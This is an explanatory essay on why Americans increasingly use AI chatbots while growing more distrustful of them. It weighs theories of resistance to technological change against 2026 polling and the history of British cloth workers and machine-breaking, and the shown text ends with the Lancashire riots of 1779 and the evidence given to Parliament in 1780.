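# Why people use AI and distrust it: resistance to rapid change and the parallel with the Industrial Revolution

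## What needs explaining: rising use and rising worry

Public distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) has grown in the United States over the same years in which chatbots such as ChatGPT have become common at home and at work. A graduation speech on 8 May 2026 made that distrust national news. Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the property developer Tavistock, told arts, humanities and communication graduates of the University of Central Florida that change can be daunting and called AI "the next Industrial Revolution". The graduates booed. Caulfield turned to the people behind her, asked what had happened, and tried again: "Only a few years ago, AI was not a factor in our lives". The graduates cheered. Mediaite's *College Graduation Speaker Shocked When Students Loudly Boo Her* reports that she then said AI was now in the palm of our hands, and the graduates booed again.

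In her prepared speech, Caulfield recalled her own graduation years, when the internet was new and mobile phones were getting smaller (Shibu, 2026, *She Praised AI in Her Graduation Speech*). People feared for their jobs then too, she said, and the result was Apple, Google and Meta. On that view, a crowd that boos AI is reacting as crowds do to anything new. Many people in the industry seem to agree. Executives at several leading AI labs told reporters for Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) that the bad polls surprised them, and they regard AI as just as inevitable as the internet was.

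The graduates gave other reasons. In News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI* (2026), Madison Fuentes, a new creative writing graduate, said that students accept that AI exists but object that "it's taking away job opportunities from us". Houda Eletr, a communication graduate, called Caulfield a "corporate mouthpiece" and booed her agenda as well as the technology. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) describes another ceremony that year, where a college president told the audience that a new AI system was reading out the graduates' names. The system had missed some of them, and the crowd, which had not chosen the software, booed too.

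Use of AI and worry about it are rising together. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that by June, 52% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The people booing in Florida belong to both trends, and many of them had probably used a chatbot that week. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Fortune, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which about half of Americans aged 14 to 29 said they used AI daily or weekly, while their anger about it had grown since the year before.

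### Four meanings of "trust in AI"

Some of the puzzle of why people use AI but distrust it comes from the word "trust", so people aren't necessarily confused or telling pollsters one thing and doing another. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, covers 29 studies of trust in AI and notes that they define trust in several ways. It helps to separate four things.

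Use means only whether a person uses AI tools, so it is weak evidence of approval. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, point out that people may use a technology because it is convenient, because their employer requires it, because switching is a nuisance or because they have no real alternative. An office worker whose firm builds an assistant into the email program counts as a user.

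Trust in output is the belief that an AI tool's answers are accurate. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025 only 5% of Americans trusted information from AI "a lot", while 45% trusted it "some". Trust also varies with the stakes, so the same person may accept a chatbot's recipe but check its medical advice.

Trust in institutions is confidence that AI companies will act responsibly and that governments will regulate them effectively. Even a careful measure of trust in the tool can leave this out. Lai, Ran and colleagues built a ten-item scale covering how capable, responsive and transparent the system seems, and tested it on 934 adults in China. In interviews before the survey, people also raised privacy and the accountability of institutions, but the researchers treated these as considerations surrounding trust and left them out of the scale. A person could therefore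 score high on it and still expect the company to misuse personal data. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats confidence in governments mainly as a belief that they are competent, meaning that they have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules, so someone can lack this confidence even if they think the government means well.

Finally, expected social effect is whether a person thinks AI will be good or bad for society, as distinct from good or bad for them personally. In the February 2026 Pew survey, 40% of Americans expected a negative effect on society and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves.

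The four do move together to some extent. In NORC's November survey, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, against 20% of those who never used it, and daily users were also the most hopeful about society. But the link is loose. Among occasional users, 56% had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, and 63% expected AI to make American society worse over the next 20 years. Since those shares add up to 119%, at least 19% of occasional users must have held both views, though the figure is approximate because the group numbered roughly 280 people.

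### The letter writer and the data centre

An everyday example shows how use and worry can go together. A man who runs the office of a small plumbing firm drafts his letters to customers with a chatbot, which saves him an hour most days. He likes the phrasing but checks the prices and dates himself, because the chatbot once got one wrong. When a developer applies to build a data centre (a large building full of the computers that run AI) a mile from his house, he signs the petition against it.

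Most of the reasons Americans give for opposing data centres, such as the strain on local water supplies, have nothing to do with the quality of the office manager's letters. In a survey reported in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of the opponents mentioned the resources the buildings consume, chiefly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding and other effects on local life, and a similar share feared higher bills or other economic costs. Only a minority gave AI itself as the reason. The office manager may also distrust the institutions involved, doubting that the company will keep its promises about noise or that the county will enforce them.

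A neighbour might call him a hypocrite, since the chatbot he uses for his letters runs in a data centre like the one he opposes. The neighbour would be partly right, because developers would need fewer data centres if everybody stopped using chatbots. But if he alone stopped, he would lose the hour it saves him and the developer would build anyway. He might also be content with data centres where water is plentiful, or where the company pays for its own power lines, much as people who drive every day object to a motorway through their village.

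*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect it to have a negative effect on the country (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a data centre in their own area (60% against 64%). At least three in ten heavy users therefore opposed a local data centre without expecting AI to harm the country. In a Caltech survey, more than 60% of respondents opposed a very large data centre nearby, but moderate and heavy chatbot users were noticeably more favourable than the rest. It is therefore unsettled whether using AI softens this sort of opposition, though many users do oppose the data centres.

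### The Industrial Revolution in outline

Caulfield's comparison relied on her audience knowing how the Industrial Revolution had turned out. It began in Britain around 1760 and had transformed the country by about 1850, as work that people had done by hand, often at home, moved to powered machines in factories. Cloth-making changed first. In the middle of the eighteenth century, families spun thread and wove it in their own cottages, and traders carried the goods by packhorse. In 1764 or 1765 James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, invented the spinning jenny, which let one person spin eight threads at a time and, in later versions, as many as 120. Richard Arkwright's water frame made stronger yarn but needed a water wheel to drive it, so the spinners had to come to the machine. Steam engines later let mills operate away from rivers, and canals and railways carried their goods.

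Who gained from mechanization depended on which job the machines took over next. Spinning was the first step in cloth-making to be mechanized. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) explains that weavers did well out of this because they still worked by hand and their yarn was now cheap. Mill owners prospered and buyers got cheaper cloth, but hand spinners, most of them women working at home, lost their trade. Then, within the span of a long life, factories took up the power loom and the handloom weavers' trade collapsed too. In the Lancashire town of Bolton in 1826, 1,500 of some 6,000 handloom weavers had no work and another 1,500 had half their usual amount.

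*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) emphasizes this gap between an industry's success and its workers' pay. Cotton grew into one of the largest sectors of the British economy, yet the real wages of cotton weavers (what their pay could buy) did not rise for decades. Factory workers were also supervised much more closely than people who had worked at home. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, at first believed that machinery was bound to help workers but changed his mind, probably after watching what happened in textiles. By then some workers had already resisted, most famously the Luddites, who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816.

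Industry made Britain far richer in the long run, which supports Caulfield's optimism, but the gains took decades. A weaver aged 25 in 1815 was 60 by 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages when it comes with new kinds of work or with enough extra hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise where workers cannot press for a share of the gains. They think AI could have the same effect as the power loom, raising average productivity while replacing many workers and worsening the jobs of others. A 22-year-old with a degree in creative writing could take "the next Industrial Revolution" to mean that the benefits will come in her grandchildren's lifetime rather than her own.

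### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

Five explanations could account for people using AI more while they worry about it more.

1. Inertia: people and societies resist change, rapid change most of all, whatever its content.
2. Threatened livelihoods: people object because AI may take their work or their income.
3. Distrust of institutions: people doubt that AI companies will act responsibly or that governments will make them.
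4. Pressure to adopt: people use tools they would sooner do without, because employers, schools or competitors leave them little choice.
5. Different questions getting different answers: use and worry concern separate things, and a pollster's wording moves the figures further.

Caulfield's speech relied on inertia, and Fuentes was talking about livelihoods. Both may be right, since all five explanations could operate at once, even in one person. The boos don't show which explanation applies, and neither does much of the polling. In Pew's February survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, which could reflect either inertia or fear of losing a job. The explanations can be distinguished only where their predictions differ, and different predictions call for different kinds of evidence.

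Petitions, threatening letters and other documents from the Industrial Revolution record which machines workers attacked, which they left alone, and what they asked for. If workers resisted mainly out of inertia, they should have cared more about how new a machine was than about what it did to wages. Researchers can check the workers' account statistically by comparing places where machines took away work with places where they did not.

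Annenberg's researchers found that opposition to local data centres was highest among adults under 30, although inertia suggests that older people would worry more. The Economics Observatory, a British site on which economists answer policy questions, found in international polling that richer countries are gloomier about AI than poorer ones, and inertia gives no obvious reason for this either. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American polls with different wording. The share with a favourable view ranged from 9%, in a poll that offered a middle answer, to 34%, in one that asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five polls, so wording can explain the size of the gap but hardly its direction.

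Surveys cannot easily establish causes, because people who fear for their jobs differ from other people in many ways. Experimenters address this by changing one thing at a time, for instance by telling some randomly chosen participants that a machine threatens their occupation. Observed behaviour is the best guide to whether people use a tool only under pressure. If they drop it as soon as their employer stops requiring it, they were never keen on it. The record of earlier technologies bears directly on Caulfield's argument. If Americans greeted the internet and the mobile phone with the same hostility and then got over it, inertia explains a great deal. Otherwise, the boos need another explanation.

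## Theories: why change meets resistance and why people adopt anyway

Caulfield interpreted the booing as a reaction to newness. That explanation is hard to test because the people who resisted new machines in the past usually also stood to lose from them. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, allows for both causes. An economic historian at Northwestern University who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, he regards technological progress as the main source of modern prosperity, but still thinks that most of the resistance to it has been rational.

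### Stability and duds

Mokyr starts from Adam Smith's insight that nobody designs an economy. It organizes itself as millions of people act without a common plan, and so do languages, sciences and production methods. Such a system can function only if most of it stays the same from day to day. Parents correct their children's grammar, engineers learn from textbooks and each other, and older workers train younger ones in the methods they know. Even an excellent appliance won't sell if its plug doesn't fit the wall socket. People can keep a system stable in these ways without disliking progress.

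Mokyr considers some resistance useful because most inventions are duds and nobody can tell which until somebody tries them. Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 new inventions, 90 are duds that lose 10 each and 10 are good ones that gain 50 each. A society that adopts everything gains 500 and loses 900, for a net loss of 400. A society that rejects everything stays at zero. If people are sceptical enough to reject 72 of the duds but also reject two good inventions, they gain 400 and lose 180, for a net gain of 220. If they reject all the duds and nine of the ten good inventions, they gain only 50. Strong resistance also makes would-be inventors stop trying, which this example leaves out.

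Too little resistance can also do harm. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, gives the example of American aircraft makers after the First World War, who changed their designs so rapidly that they probably delayed the cheap standard aeroplane. He also thinks inertia helps explain why technological change so often comes in bursts. Barriers to new techniques hold for a long time, and once they give way, change may be unstoppable for a while. He sees a similar pattern in the biological theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

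Inertia of this kind is widespread but mild. It can explain why an office keeps its old software for years after something better has appeared. But people don't protest over incompatibility alone, so their anger must have another cause.

### People with something to lose

Mokyr thinks history bears little resemblance to the simplest economic models, in which workers replaced by machines find new jobs immediately and nobody has a reason to object. He accepts that, on the whole, better technology created as many jobs as it destroyed. But the new jobs were never the same as the old ones, and workers spent time unemployed in between. They could lose their standing in the trade and control over their hours, and many had to move away from their families. A worker could reasonably object to all this even if the new job paid as well.

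Machine owners have resisted new technology much less often than skilled workers have. Mokyr attributes the difference to what each group can sell. When steam power made water-mill sites less valuable, mill owners in Lancashire lost money on the sites, but they could buy steam engines and share in the new profits. A craftsman of fifty can't sell his skill and buy another. His children will manage well, but he learns more slowly than his apprentice and has fewer working years left to benefit from retraining.

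Adults under 30 were the most opposed to local data centres in Annenberg's survey, although on this reasoning older skilled workers should resist most. The reasoning could still hold if AI mainly takes over the tasks that firms used to give to beginners. New graduates have just spent years and a lot of money on skills, and have had no time to earn any of it back.

People who expect to lose by a new technology can do little about it as customers. Those who like a product can support it by buying it, but those who hate it can only decline to buy, which has the same effect as not caring, and other people go on buying. According to Mokyr, this is why resistance almost always takes place outside the market, through laws, licences, tariffs and safety rules, or through strikes, arson and riots. In 1561, under the influence of a metalworkers' guild, Nuremberg's city council made a coppersmith promise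 not to sell his improved lathe outside his own craft, and then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild of Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way to make bentwood furniture, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker, but it lost. Protest can also be a way of getting a ban. *Innovation and Its Discontents* (2016) gives the examples of Ottoman calligraphers and of the Irish opponents of genetically modified potatoes who marched through Dublin in 2002.

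Mokyr puts the choice between market and politics into a formula. Let 1 stand for adopting a new technique and 0 for rejecting it. Then

G = aM + bD + (1 − a − b)V

Here G is the decision of society as a whole. M is the market's outcome, D is the decision of some smaller body, such as a parliament, a court or a panel of experts (Mokyr also counts a violent mob), and V is the result of a popular vote. The weights a and b are the shares of decisions that fall to the market and to the smaller body. People who expect to lose in the market will first try to reduce a, for example by demanding that an official license the technique, and will then try to win over the official. Most small improvements never meet this kind of resistance. For example, there was no public outcry when printers went from dot-matrix to ink-jet.

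Both ends of this formula apply to AI in the United States. Chatbots reach people through the market, where people who dislike them cannot vote against them. A data centre usually needs permission from local officials, who hold hearings. This may be one reason so much anger is directed at data centres, although only a minority of the opponents in Gallup's survey cited AI itself.

Losers also tend to organize better than winners. Suppose a machine saves a million buyers 1 each a year and costs 1,000 craftsmen 500 each. The buyers gain a million and the craftsmen lose half a million, so the machine brings a net gain. Yet the craftsmen will protest because each stands to lose 500, while a saving of 1 is too small to make any buyer write to a member of parliament. Mokyr takes this logic from the economist Mancur Olson and adds that resisters do better when they live close together and belong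 to an old trade that is used to acting jointly. He also thinks the government's attitude matters a great deal, and uses it to explain much of the difference between Britain and France.

People who gain from one invention often resist the next. Scribes' guilds fought the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost. The printers then formed guilds, which kept the press much as it was for three centuries. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel took legal action to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts. Mokyr concludes, in a later book quoted in Reason's *Accelerating Change*, that technological progress "creates the very forces that eventually destroy it". That seems too strong, since the scribes failed to stop the press.

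Almost anyone who opposes a machine can be found to have some interest in the matter, so explaining resistance by interests is worth much more if researchers work out who will lose before they look at who protests. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, notes that a group opposing a new technique may be content to see the old one go but want a different replacement from the one the market would choose. Nurses who object to software that does their job might welcome software that does their paperwork, and a pollster who asks them only whether they favour AI will miss this.

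### Objections from people with nothing to lose

Some of the best-known critics of technology are intellectuals who have never lost a job to it. Mokyr thinks it is a mistake for historians to ignore them, since their motives are usually sincere and their influence lasts. One motive is a strong dislike of risk. Suppose a new building material has a 95% chance of saving a country 100 and a 5% chance of costing it 1,000. The average gain is 95 − 50 = 45, but a cautious person may prefer to do without the material. Mokyr concedes that nobody can prove such a person irrational, because risk aversion is a preference like any other. He replies that surprises can be good as well as bad, and that later technology can usually repair the damage.

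Thirty years later, Mokyr (2023) sounded less sure of the repairs. In *Economic Progress and its Discontents*, he recalls that builders prized asbestos for decades before doctors understood its dangers in the 1960s. Motorists burned leaded petrol for about fifty years while it damaged people's brains. He calls fossil fuels the worst case, because nobody who built an early steam engine could have known about climate change. He says people are scared of what is radically new, "sometimes with very good reason".

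Another motive is the harm that users of a technology cause other people without paying for it, which economists call an externality. Early factories, for example, polluted the air without paying for the damage. Mokyr points out that the problem is worse with new technology, because people may not yet know what the damage is, let alone who should pay for it. *Man Vs. Machine*, his review in *Reason* of a book by the technology critic Kirkpatrick Sale, describes two objections of a more moral kind. Many critics feel that technology is unnatural and that people have a duty to pass on the world as they found it. Many also believe that machines dehumanize the people who work with them or depend on them. Mokyr finds the evidence for this loose but thinks it would be rash to dismiss the argument.

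The same review mentions an "intuitive dislike of change", the attitude of people who see no reason to fix what isn't broken. It is the only motive in this group that is strictly inertia. Critics who fear accidents or pollution object to the particular technology and would presumably stop if it proved safe and clean.

Mokyr insists that these critics have nothing in common with the victims of new machines, but in practice the two can be hard to tell apart. In the 1880s, American meatpackers campaigned for meat inspection, ostensibly to protect the public, when their real worry was competition from refrigerated railway cars. Among the graduates who booed the speech in Florida, Fuentes spoke about jobs and Eletr objected to a corporate agenda, but quite possibly each agreed with the other.

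### How fast is too fast

Unlike the theories so far, Karl Polanyi's explains why the speed of change matters. Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, thought speed was often as important as direction. His example in *The Great Transformation* (1944) was the enclosures in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, when landlords fenced off fields and common land, often to turn ploughland into sheep pasture. Sheep farming needed few workers, so families who had lived by farming lost their homes and their work. The Tudor and early Stuart kings tried to prevent this with laws and commissions of inquiry but failed, and later historians often judged the policy futile. Polanyi argued that by slowing the enclosures, the Crown gave people time to find other work, much of it in the growing cloth trade, and that the same change could have been ruinous at full speed.

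Suppose enclosure will take away the living of 50 families in a district, and the cloth trade can take on two families a year. If the landlords enclose gradually over 25 years, each family that loses its land finds a place. If they do it in five years, ten families lose their living each year and only two find a new one, leaving 40 families without one. The cloth trade then needs another 20 years to take them all on. The district looks the same after 25 years in either case, but in the faster one most of the families have spent years destitute. For Polanyi, "too fast" means faster than people can find a new living. This differs from a dislike of speed itself, because a rapid change would do little harm where work was plentiful.

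A weakness in Polanyi's case is that he couldn't observe an England without the Tudor laws, so he had to judge how much they slowed the enclosures and how bad a faster change would have been. Delay also hurts people who would have gained sooner. Mokyr also worries about the speed and direction of modern innovation, but he thinks standing still would be more dangerous.

The American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" to explain why rapid change causes problems. In *Social Change* (1922) he argued that a society's tools tend to change first, and that its laws, customs and institutions catch up later, sometimes much later. One of his examples was industrial accidents. American factories filled with dangerous machinery in the late nineteenth century, but the courts kept applying rules from the days of small workshops, under which injured workers often got nothing. Most states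 passed laws to compensate them only after 1910. Until then workers had a real grievance, which better laws could remedy without removing the machines.

Ogburn's theory fits a good deal of the present worry about AI, especially people's doubts that governments will regulate it well. Its weakness is that it treats technology as fixed and expects everything else to adjust. It also leaves open who decides what counts as having caught up, and a mill owner and a weaver would not have agreed on that. Mokyr has a similar idea, but he argues that technology and institutions develop together. In his view, a technique that arrives from elsewhere can therefore disrupt a society whose institutions did not develop with it, and resistance may be a form of defence.

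Constant change may also be unpleasant in itself. Mokyr distinguishes resistance to a one-time change from resistance to living in a world where producers must keep adapting just to keep up. Employers may dislike that world as much as their workers do. A person could reasonably welcome every new tool of the last ten years and still be tired of learning them.

### Weighing a change from where one stands

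Psychologists and economists have found that people tend to favor an option because it is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave students a series of imaginary choices, one of which was how to invest an inheritance in options such as company shares or government bonds. Some students read only that they had inherited cash. Others read that most of the money was already in one of the investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. An investment attracted more students when the money was already there. The same pattern appeared in real decisions: when Harvard offered its staff new health plans, long-serving employees were much less likely to choose them than newly hired colleagues with the same options.

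Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought some of this was rational, since switching takes time and somebody who chose carefully once has little reason to choose again. They thought another part came from loss aversion, an idea the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had set out in 1979. People feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, and they measure both against their current situation.

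Suppose a new machine gives a worker a 60% chance of gaining 100 a month and a 40% chance of losing 100. On average this is worth 60 − 40 = +20, so a worker who weighs gains and losses equally should accept it. If losses count double, the same offer is worth 60 − (2 × 40) = −20, and the worker should refuse. Such a worker will accept only if the chance of gaining is above two-thirds. Counting losses double may be sensible for a family without savings, which can do without an extra 100 more easily than miss the rent.

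Suppose everybody knows in advance which 60 of 100 workers will each gain 100 and which 40 will each lose 100. The total is still positive, with 6,000 in gains against 4,000 in losses, but the 40 losers will object even without loss aversion. The winners could compensate them by giving up about 67 each and would still keep 33. Mokyr explains that this seldom happens directly because somebody has to identify the losers and measure their losses, people may exaggerate what they lost, and each winner would rather the others paid. Loss aversion should therefore matter most before people know whom a technology will hurt, and ordinary self-interest explains more afterwards.

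Loss aversion can also make people defend a technology they once disliked. Before the office manager at the plumbing firm had a chatbot, the hour it could save him was a possible gain. Now that he is used to finishing early, giving up the chatbot would be a loss, and he would probably feel that loss more strongly than he felt the appeal of saving the hour.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to tell status quo bias from good reasons for opposing a change. They suggest asking anyone who thinks increasing something would be bad whether reducing it would be good. Suppose a hospital uses software to read a tenth of its X-rays, and a doctor opposes raising the share to a fifth. If she wants it lowered, her view is at least consistent. If she opposes lowering it too, she must believe that a tenth happens to be about right, and Bostrom and Ord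 think she owes an explanation. If she has none, it is fair to suspect status quo bias.

She might well have an explanation. Changing the share in either direction could mean retraining the staff, or the hospital may already have chosen the tenth that software reads best. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs and risks of changing can be good reasons not to change, and their second version of the test takes the cost of changing into account. They imagine that a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that people prevent this with a treatment that raises it permanently. Years later the chemical disappears. If people would not then undo the treatment to return to the old level, it is hard to see why they should have opposed raising intelligence in the first place.

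The reversal test is little help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to allow a data centre, because it works on things that come in degrees. It also detects status quo bias only in people who want exactly what they have. Most Americans in Pew's February survey said that AI was advancing too quickly. Presumably they would like it to go more slowly, so they would pass the test. A handloom weaver who wanted fewer power looms out of self-interest would also pass, as would somebody who simply preferred the world as it was in 1995, because both want a change in a particular direction.

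### Why people adopt what they distrust

The man at the plumbing firm knows that his chatbot makes mistakes. Suppose that a letter takes him 15 minutes to write. A chatbot's draft takes four minutes to request and check, and three drafts in ten contain an error that takes five minutes to put right. The average cost is 4 + (0.3 × 5) = 5.5 minutes, so he saves 9.5 minutes a letter. Even if every draft contained an error, he would spend nine minutes and save six. In general, using the tool pays whenever

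c + pf < w

where c is the time it takes to get and check a draft, p the chance of an error, f the time it takes to fix one, and w the time it takes to do the job by hand. A person's trust in the output is, in effect, a guess about p. When mistakes are quick to find and fix, that guess hardly matters, and people can use a tool heavily without trusting it.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole is harmless can check the answer only by seeing a doctor, which they hoped to avoid. If they act on the answer without checking, they have to trust it. We would therefore expect people to use AI most where its work is easy to check, as in drafting letters or writing a program they can run at once. But checking is dull, and someone who finds no mistakes in fifty letters may stop doing it. From then on they are trusting the chatbot, even if they tell a pollster they distrust it.

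Distrust of the company behind the tool may have even less effect on what he does, because the time he saves is certain and immediate, while the misuse of his data is only possible and perhaps years away. As with the data centre, his stopping alone would change nothing.

People sometimes have a reason to use a product they would rather nobody had. Economists call this a collective trap. Suppose a product gives each user in a group of ten a benefit of 3, but each person who adopts it makes all ten worse off by 0.5, including themselves. The first person to adopt gains 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Each person's outcome depends on how many of the other nine have adopted.

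| Others who have adopted | Outcome if this person adopts | Outcome if this person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 9 | −2 | −4.5 |

Adopting leaves a person 2.5 better off in every row, so everyone adopts. Each person then gains 3 from their own adoption and loses 0.5 for each of the ten adopters, which leaves everyone at −2. They would all have been at 0 if nobody had started, because each adoption gives its user 3 but takes a total of 5 from the group. Yet a person who quits alone drops from −2 to −4.5.

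Job applications may work like this. The first applicant to polish a covering letter with a chatbot stands out. When everybody does it, all the letters read well, so employers learn nothing from them and add another round of interviews. No applicant gains by going back to writing unaided. It is therefore consistent for an applicant to use a chatbot every week and still be willing to vote to ban chatbots from job applications. In the ten-person example, all ten would vote against the product, but the market would deliver it to all ten, so M is 1 and V is 0 in the formula for social decisions.

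A trap exists only when the benefit to the user is larger than the harm one adoption does to any one person and smaller than the harm it does to the whole group. If each adoption in the example harmed everyone by only 0.2, each person would end at 3 − 2 = +1 and be glad of the product. The example assumes that everyone is alike and leaves out benefits to people who don't use the product, such as lower prices. Real cases will be more mixed, and economists have run experiments to test whether products such as social media are traps of this kind.

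A product can also be widely used because it becomes more valuable as more people have it. Mokyr notes that some techniques cannot succeed until enough people have adopted them. He considers IBM's OS/2 operating system far better than its rival, but says it failed because it was not compatible enough with what others used. A telephone was of little use to its first owner, but later it was a nuisance to be without one. Most people were glad that their neighbours had telephones, whereas the users of a trap would like their neighbours to give it up. Sales figures look the same in both cases, so rising use of AI cannot show which of them it resembles.

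### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about who will resist a technology, when and how they will resist it, and whether people will calm down as they get used to it.

| Theory | Who should resist | When | By what means | Does familiarity calm them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in stability | Anyone whose habits or equipment it doesn't fit | Before it has proved itself | Ignoring it, keeping to old standards | Yes, once it works |
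| Threatened skills and equipment | Workers with specialized skills, especially older ones | When the machine reaches their task | Law, strikes, sabotage | No; an equally good job would |
| Objections of principle | People with no direct stake | While dangers are unknown or costs unpaid | Writing and campaigning | Only if experience removes the danger |
| Pace of change (Polanyi) | People who lose work faster than new work appears | In rapid spells when jobs are scarce | Appeals for delay and protection | No; time and new jobs do |
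| Cultural lag (Ogburn) | People whom existing rules fail to protect | Between the technology and the new rules | Demands for regulation | No; better rules do |
| Status quo bias and loss aversion | Almost anyone | Before they adopt it | Declining to switch | Yes, and they may come to defend it |
| Collective trap | Users as well as non-users | After many people have adopted | Calls for limits on everyone | No |

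The most useful test is whether distrust fades with familiarity, because theories based on a general dislike of change predict that it will. The hopefulness of daily users in NORC's survey could mean that use calms people or that hopeful people use AI more. Following the same people over several years would help separate these explanations, particularly if some of them worked in jobs that AI was taking over. If those workers remained hostile while other users relaxed, a general dislike of change could not easily explain the difference.

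Polanyi and the inertia theories both predict more resistance to rapid change than to slow change, so comparing fast and slow changes cannot show which is right. They differ on whether the job market matters. If Polanyi is right, even a very fast change should provoke little protest in a town where people who lose their jobs soon find others as good. If people dislike speed itself, protest there should be about as strong as in a town where good new jobs are scarce.

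People attached to their existing habits would be expected to ignore a new tool. About half of American adults were using chatbots a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that these users are not strongly attached to their own habits. They could still be reluctant to see schools, workplaces and government change as quickly, and separate survey questions would have to cover those changes.

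## The documentary record: cloth workers and machines in Britain, 1760s to 1816

The men who broke stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811 earned their living on stocking frames, hand-worked knitting machines that had existed for about two centuries. The Lancashire weavers who attacked power looms the next spring wove yarn that other machines had spun. Since both groups relied on machines for their work, they are unlikely to have disliked machinery in general, although "Luddite" now commonly means someone who hates new technology. Letters, petitions, newspapers and evidence to Parliament give a better idea of what these workers objected to.

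Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, complained that even specialists still treated machine-breaking as blind rage. He distinguished two kinds. In the first, workers wrecked machines to put pressure on an employer, much as they might burn his hay or slash his cloth, and had nothing against the machines themselves. Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s, for example, won a good pay rise. In the second, workers attacked a new machine because it did their work.

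### Weavers, spinners and the jenny

In the middle of the eighteenth century, cotton weavers could rarely get enough weft, the thread that the shuttle carries across the lengthwise warp threads on a loom. *The early English cotton industry* (Daniels, 1920) notes that a Commons committee heard in 1736 that it took four spinners to supply one weaver. A weaver could spend his morning walking between spinners' cottages to collect enough weft for the rest of the day. Edward Baines's *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835) quotes an account that a weaver in a hurry brought a spinner a ribbon or a gown.

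Spinning jennies ended the shortage of weft. James Ogden recalls in *A Description of Manchester* (1783) that weavers had sometimes paid spinners more for weft than their own employers allowed them, and had not dared to complain for fear that their looms would stand idle. Country people began with jennies of about twelve spindles. Adults found the posture awkward, but children of nine to twelve worked them easily and brought money into large families. Ogden wrote that the jenny "delivered many a poor endeavouring weaver out of bondage".

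Even so, weavers opposed the first jennies, and crowds smashed some of them. Ogden explains that the weavers feared for their pay, because once weft was plentiful, manufacturers might demand finer cloth at the old price. Dorning Rasbotham, a magistrate near Bolton, replied in a printed address, reminding the weavers how the spinners had treated them and that they had opposed the fly shuttle just as loudly but now benefited from using it. Ogden adds that people then accepted jennies, but only "to a certain number of spindles".

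The fly shuttle is the strongest evidence in these documents for Gloria Caulfield's view that people get used to new things. John Kay patented it in 1733. It let a weaver send the shuttle across the loom with a jerk of one hand, so one person could weave a width of cloth that had taken two. Workmen who feared for their jobs made Kay's life so dangerous that he left for France, and cotton weavers hardly used his invention for almost thirty years. By 1783 it was in general use, apparently without objection.

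Some of that delay may have been inertia, although a weaver who was always short of yarn had little reason to weave faster. The weavers' later acceptance is easier to explain, because the weaver still worked the shuttle himself and it earned him more as the yarn supply and the trade grew. Weavers got used to the shuttle as it became more profitable, so we can't tell from this case which of the two calmed people down.

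### The Lancashire riots of 1779

In the autumn of 1779 crowds destroyed spinning machinery in north-west Lancashire. The largest attack was on the mill that Richard Arkwright and his partners owned at Birkacre, near Chorley. Lancashire Past's *Birkacre Mill Yarrow Valley Country Park near Coppull and Chorley* (2020) reports that a mill worker who tried to reason with the crowd was shot dead, and that soldiers marching from Wigan arrived to find the mill on fire. The partners put their loss at £4,400. Only five people are known to have stood trial, one of them a woman from Chorley.

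Historians often say that the rioters spared small jennies and smashed large ones. Hobsbawm puts the limit at 24 spindles and says the rioters destroyed the bigger machines because only a factory could use them. Baines had heard that the limit was 20, and that the crowds cut some larger jennies down to that size. But Baines was writing more than fifty years later, so the story needs support from sources closer to the time.

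In April 1780 Lancashire cotton spinners petitioned the House of Commons against the new patent machines, which ran on water or horse power. They said the crowd had demolished one of the largest patent machines "and a number of smaller ones", but the smaller ones may not have been jennies, so the petition doesn't settle whether crowds spared small jennies. The evidence given to a Commons committee two months later, which Daniels summarizes, is more useful. Opponents of the patent machines defended jennies of 24 spindles, arguing that these made the bigger machines unnecessary and were in the hands of the poor. They still disliked larger jennies. Together with Ogden's remark in 1783 about "a certain number of spindles", this makes it very likely that people recognized a limit, though it is less certain that every crowd kept to it.

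A small jenny fitted into a cottage, where a family could work it without an overseer. The big machines needed a mill, and their yarn drove down what people could earn at home. Witnesses told the committee that a woman spinning a single thread had earned 10 to 15 pence a day in 1764 but 3 to 5 pence by 1780. Earnings on a jenny of 24 spindles had fallen from 8 or 9 shillings a week to between 4 and 6.

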